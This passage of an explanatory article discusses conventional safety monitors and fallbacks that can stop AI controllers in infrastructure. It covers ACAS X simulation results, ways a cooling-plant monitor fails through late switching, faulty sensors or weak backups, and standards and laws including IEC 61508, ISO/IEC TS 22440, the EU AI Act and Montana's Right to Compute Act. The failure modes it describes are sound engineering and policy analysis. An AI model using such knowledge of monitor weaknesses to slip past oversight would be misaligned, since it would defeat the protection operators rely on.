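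Kouskoulas and colleagues built a safety controller of this kind for ACAS X, using the earlier proofs about when an advisory is safe. They tested it on encounters where a 2016 version of ACAS X gave an advisory that could lead to a near-collision even though a safe one existed. The safety controller prevented every near-collision as long as sensor errors stayed within the limits assumed in the proofs.

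ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report from two international standards bodies, covers using non-AI safety functions to protect AI-controlled equipment.

### How a monitor can fail

A monitor can switch too late if its settings don't match the equipment. If the monitor in the example checked only every five minutes, it would have to switch above 30 − (5 + 4) × 0.5 = 25.5°C. If engineers kept the old setting of 27.5°C, the water could reach 30°C before the monitor switched and 32°C before the backup was working.

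A faulty sensor has a similar effect. If it reads 1°C too low, the water is at 28.5°C when the monitor reads 27.5°C. A minute later the water could be at 29°C, and the backup would let it reach 31°C. Lowering the setting by 1°C would correct for this, but no margin helps if the sensor is stuck at 20°C. The plant needs a second sensor, preferably of a different type. If the monitor and the learned controller share a single sensor, one fault could make both fail (a common-cause failure).

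In the ACAS X tests, Kouskoulas and colleagues repeated the difficult encounters with sensor errors that their proofs had not allowed for. In one encounter, the estimated distance to the other aircraft jumped from 50 to 800 feet within seconds. ACAS X alone had near-collisions in about 90% of 12,109 simulated encounters, and adding the safety controller reduced the rate only to about 45%. When no advisory was provably safe, the safety controller chose the one with the largest worst-case separation, which is a sensible way to limit the damage.

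Ordinary testing would hardly have revealed the benefit. In 500,000 typical encounters, the safety controller lowered the near-collision rate by only 3.6%, from 1.69 to 1.63 per 10,000. Assessors should therefore test monitors on situations chosen to challenge them.

A fallback may also be too weak. If the backup chillers remove less heat than the servers produce on the hottest day of the year, the water keeps warming after the switch, and the chillers may be unable to recover from any starting temperature. The operator would then have to shut down some servers as well.

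Equipment that seldom runs may also fail to start. The testing formula given earlier requires about 460 successful starts in a row to show with 99% confidence that a backup fails on fewer than 1 in 100 demands. A plant that tests its backup once a month would need about 38 years to complete that many starts.

Fallbacks are harder to design for a grid than for a cooling plant. Cooling equipment can usually run harder than necessary, which wastes energy but harms nobody. A grid has no equally harmless state, because generation has to match demand at every moment and switching customers off is itself a failure. So the operator has to maintain a conventional method of running the grid and keep staff who know how to use it.

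### General rules and standards

Aviation and nuclear regulators have their own rules, but most power and cooling plants fall under more general ones. The general rules differ in whether they limit how developers make a system, how it behaves, or who can stop it.

Engineers usually start with functional safety standards such as IEC 61508, which cover control and protection systems that must work to prevent harm. BSI, the British standards body, says that existing general standards do not fully address AI in safety-critical systems, which makes AI difficult for industries to adopt.

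ISO and IEC are writing a technical specification, TS 22440, to fill this gap. *Artificial intelligence*, a summary of the first part by the German standards body DIN, lists three subjects: AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect a system using AI, and AI used to design, develop or verify safety functions. The third is the most relevant to search-discovered designs because it could cover a finished circuit or program that contains no AI.

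ISO/IEC TS 22440, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, would therefore affect both how developers make a system and how it behaves. Under it, conventional safety functions could stop the AI automatically. But it was not ready in the spring of 2026. Its third part, which gives examples, was still a committee draft when comments closed on April 11. The 2024 report covers the same three subjects but describes risks and methods without setting requirements.

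The EU AI Act is binding law and addresses all three questions. Annex III lists AI safety components in critical infrastructure, such as the electricity supply, as high-risk. Developers of high-risk systems must manage risks, use suitable training data, achieve adequate accuracy and robustness, and ensure that people can oversee and stop the system.

These requirements do not apply yet. An amending law came into force on July 27, 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives the new starting date for Annex III as December 2, 2027.

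Some of these systems may fall outside the infrastructure category. A neural network that only searches for cheaper generator settings might not count as a safety component if separate equipment protects the grid. A fixed formula or circuit might not count as an AI system, even if an AI search discovered it.

Under the amending law, the AI Act also no longer applies directly to products covered by the EU's Machinery Regulation, as SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms* explains. The European Commission can instead add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI under that regulation. These could mainly limit training, behavior or human control, depending on what the Commission writes.

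### Montana's law

Montana's Right to Compute Act, signed on April 16, 2025, requires anyone who lets a "critical artificial intelligence system" control all or part of a critical infrastructure facility to develop a risk management policy. According to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025), the state's list of such facilities has 22 categories, including power plants and water systems.

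The policy must be reasonable and consider a recognized framework for managing AI risks. But under Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025), the operator develops it "after deploying the system", with no deadline. A plan prepared under federal requirements is enough to comply. The law does not limit how developers make a system, require any particular behavior, or give anyone a new power to stop a system.

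The definitions in the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) limit it to systems based on machine learning, so an optimized table like the one in ACAS X would probably be exempt. They also exclude AI intended for "a narrow procedural task." The Act does not define the "consequential decision" that makes a system critical.

The act also makes stricter state rules difficult to adopt, though it does not affect federal regulators. If a state or local restriction on the lawful private use of computing infringes property or free-expression rights, it must be demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. A Montana agency trying to ban search-discovered designs from power plants would probably struggle to meet this test, because a less restrictive requirement, such as an independent check or a tested backup, could often provide the same protection.

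The original version of the Montana Legislature's *SB 212* (2025) was much closer to the Simplex approach. MultiState reports that it would have required operators to be able to disable the AI's control and return to human control within a reasonable time. An early version also required a fallback and a plan for running the facility without the AI, which operators would have had to test and review every year. Lawmakers removed these requirements.

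Supporters of the final version can argue that a mandatory shutdown could itself disrupt a grid or water supply, and the early version told operators to consider this risk. But the plan for running without the AI was meant to deal with that risk. Google had already built a similar handover for its cooling systems, so the requirement was practical for at least some plants.

The bill's reference to human control was one of its weaker parts. People can take over a cooling plant, where temperatures change over minutes, but a controller that acts within milliseconds needs an automatic fallback. A better version would let the operator choose a human or automatic fallback, provided that it works without the learned controller and the operator has tested it under the worst conditions the plant is likely to face.
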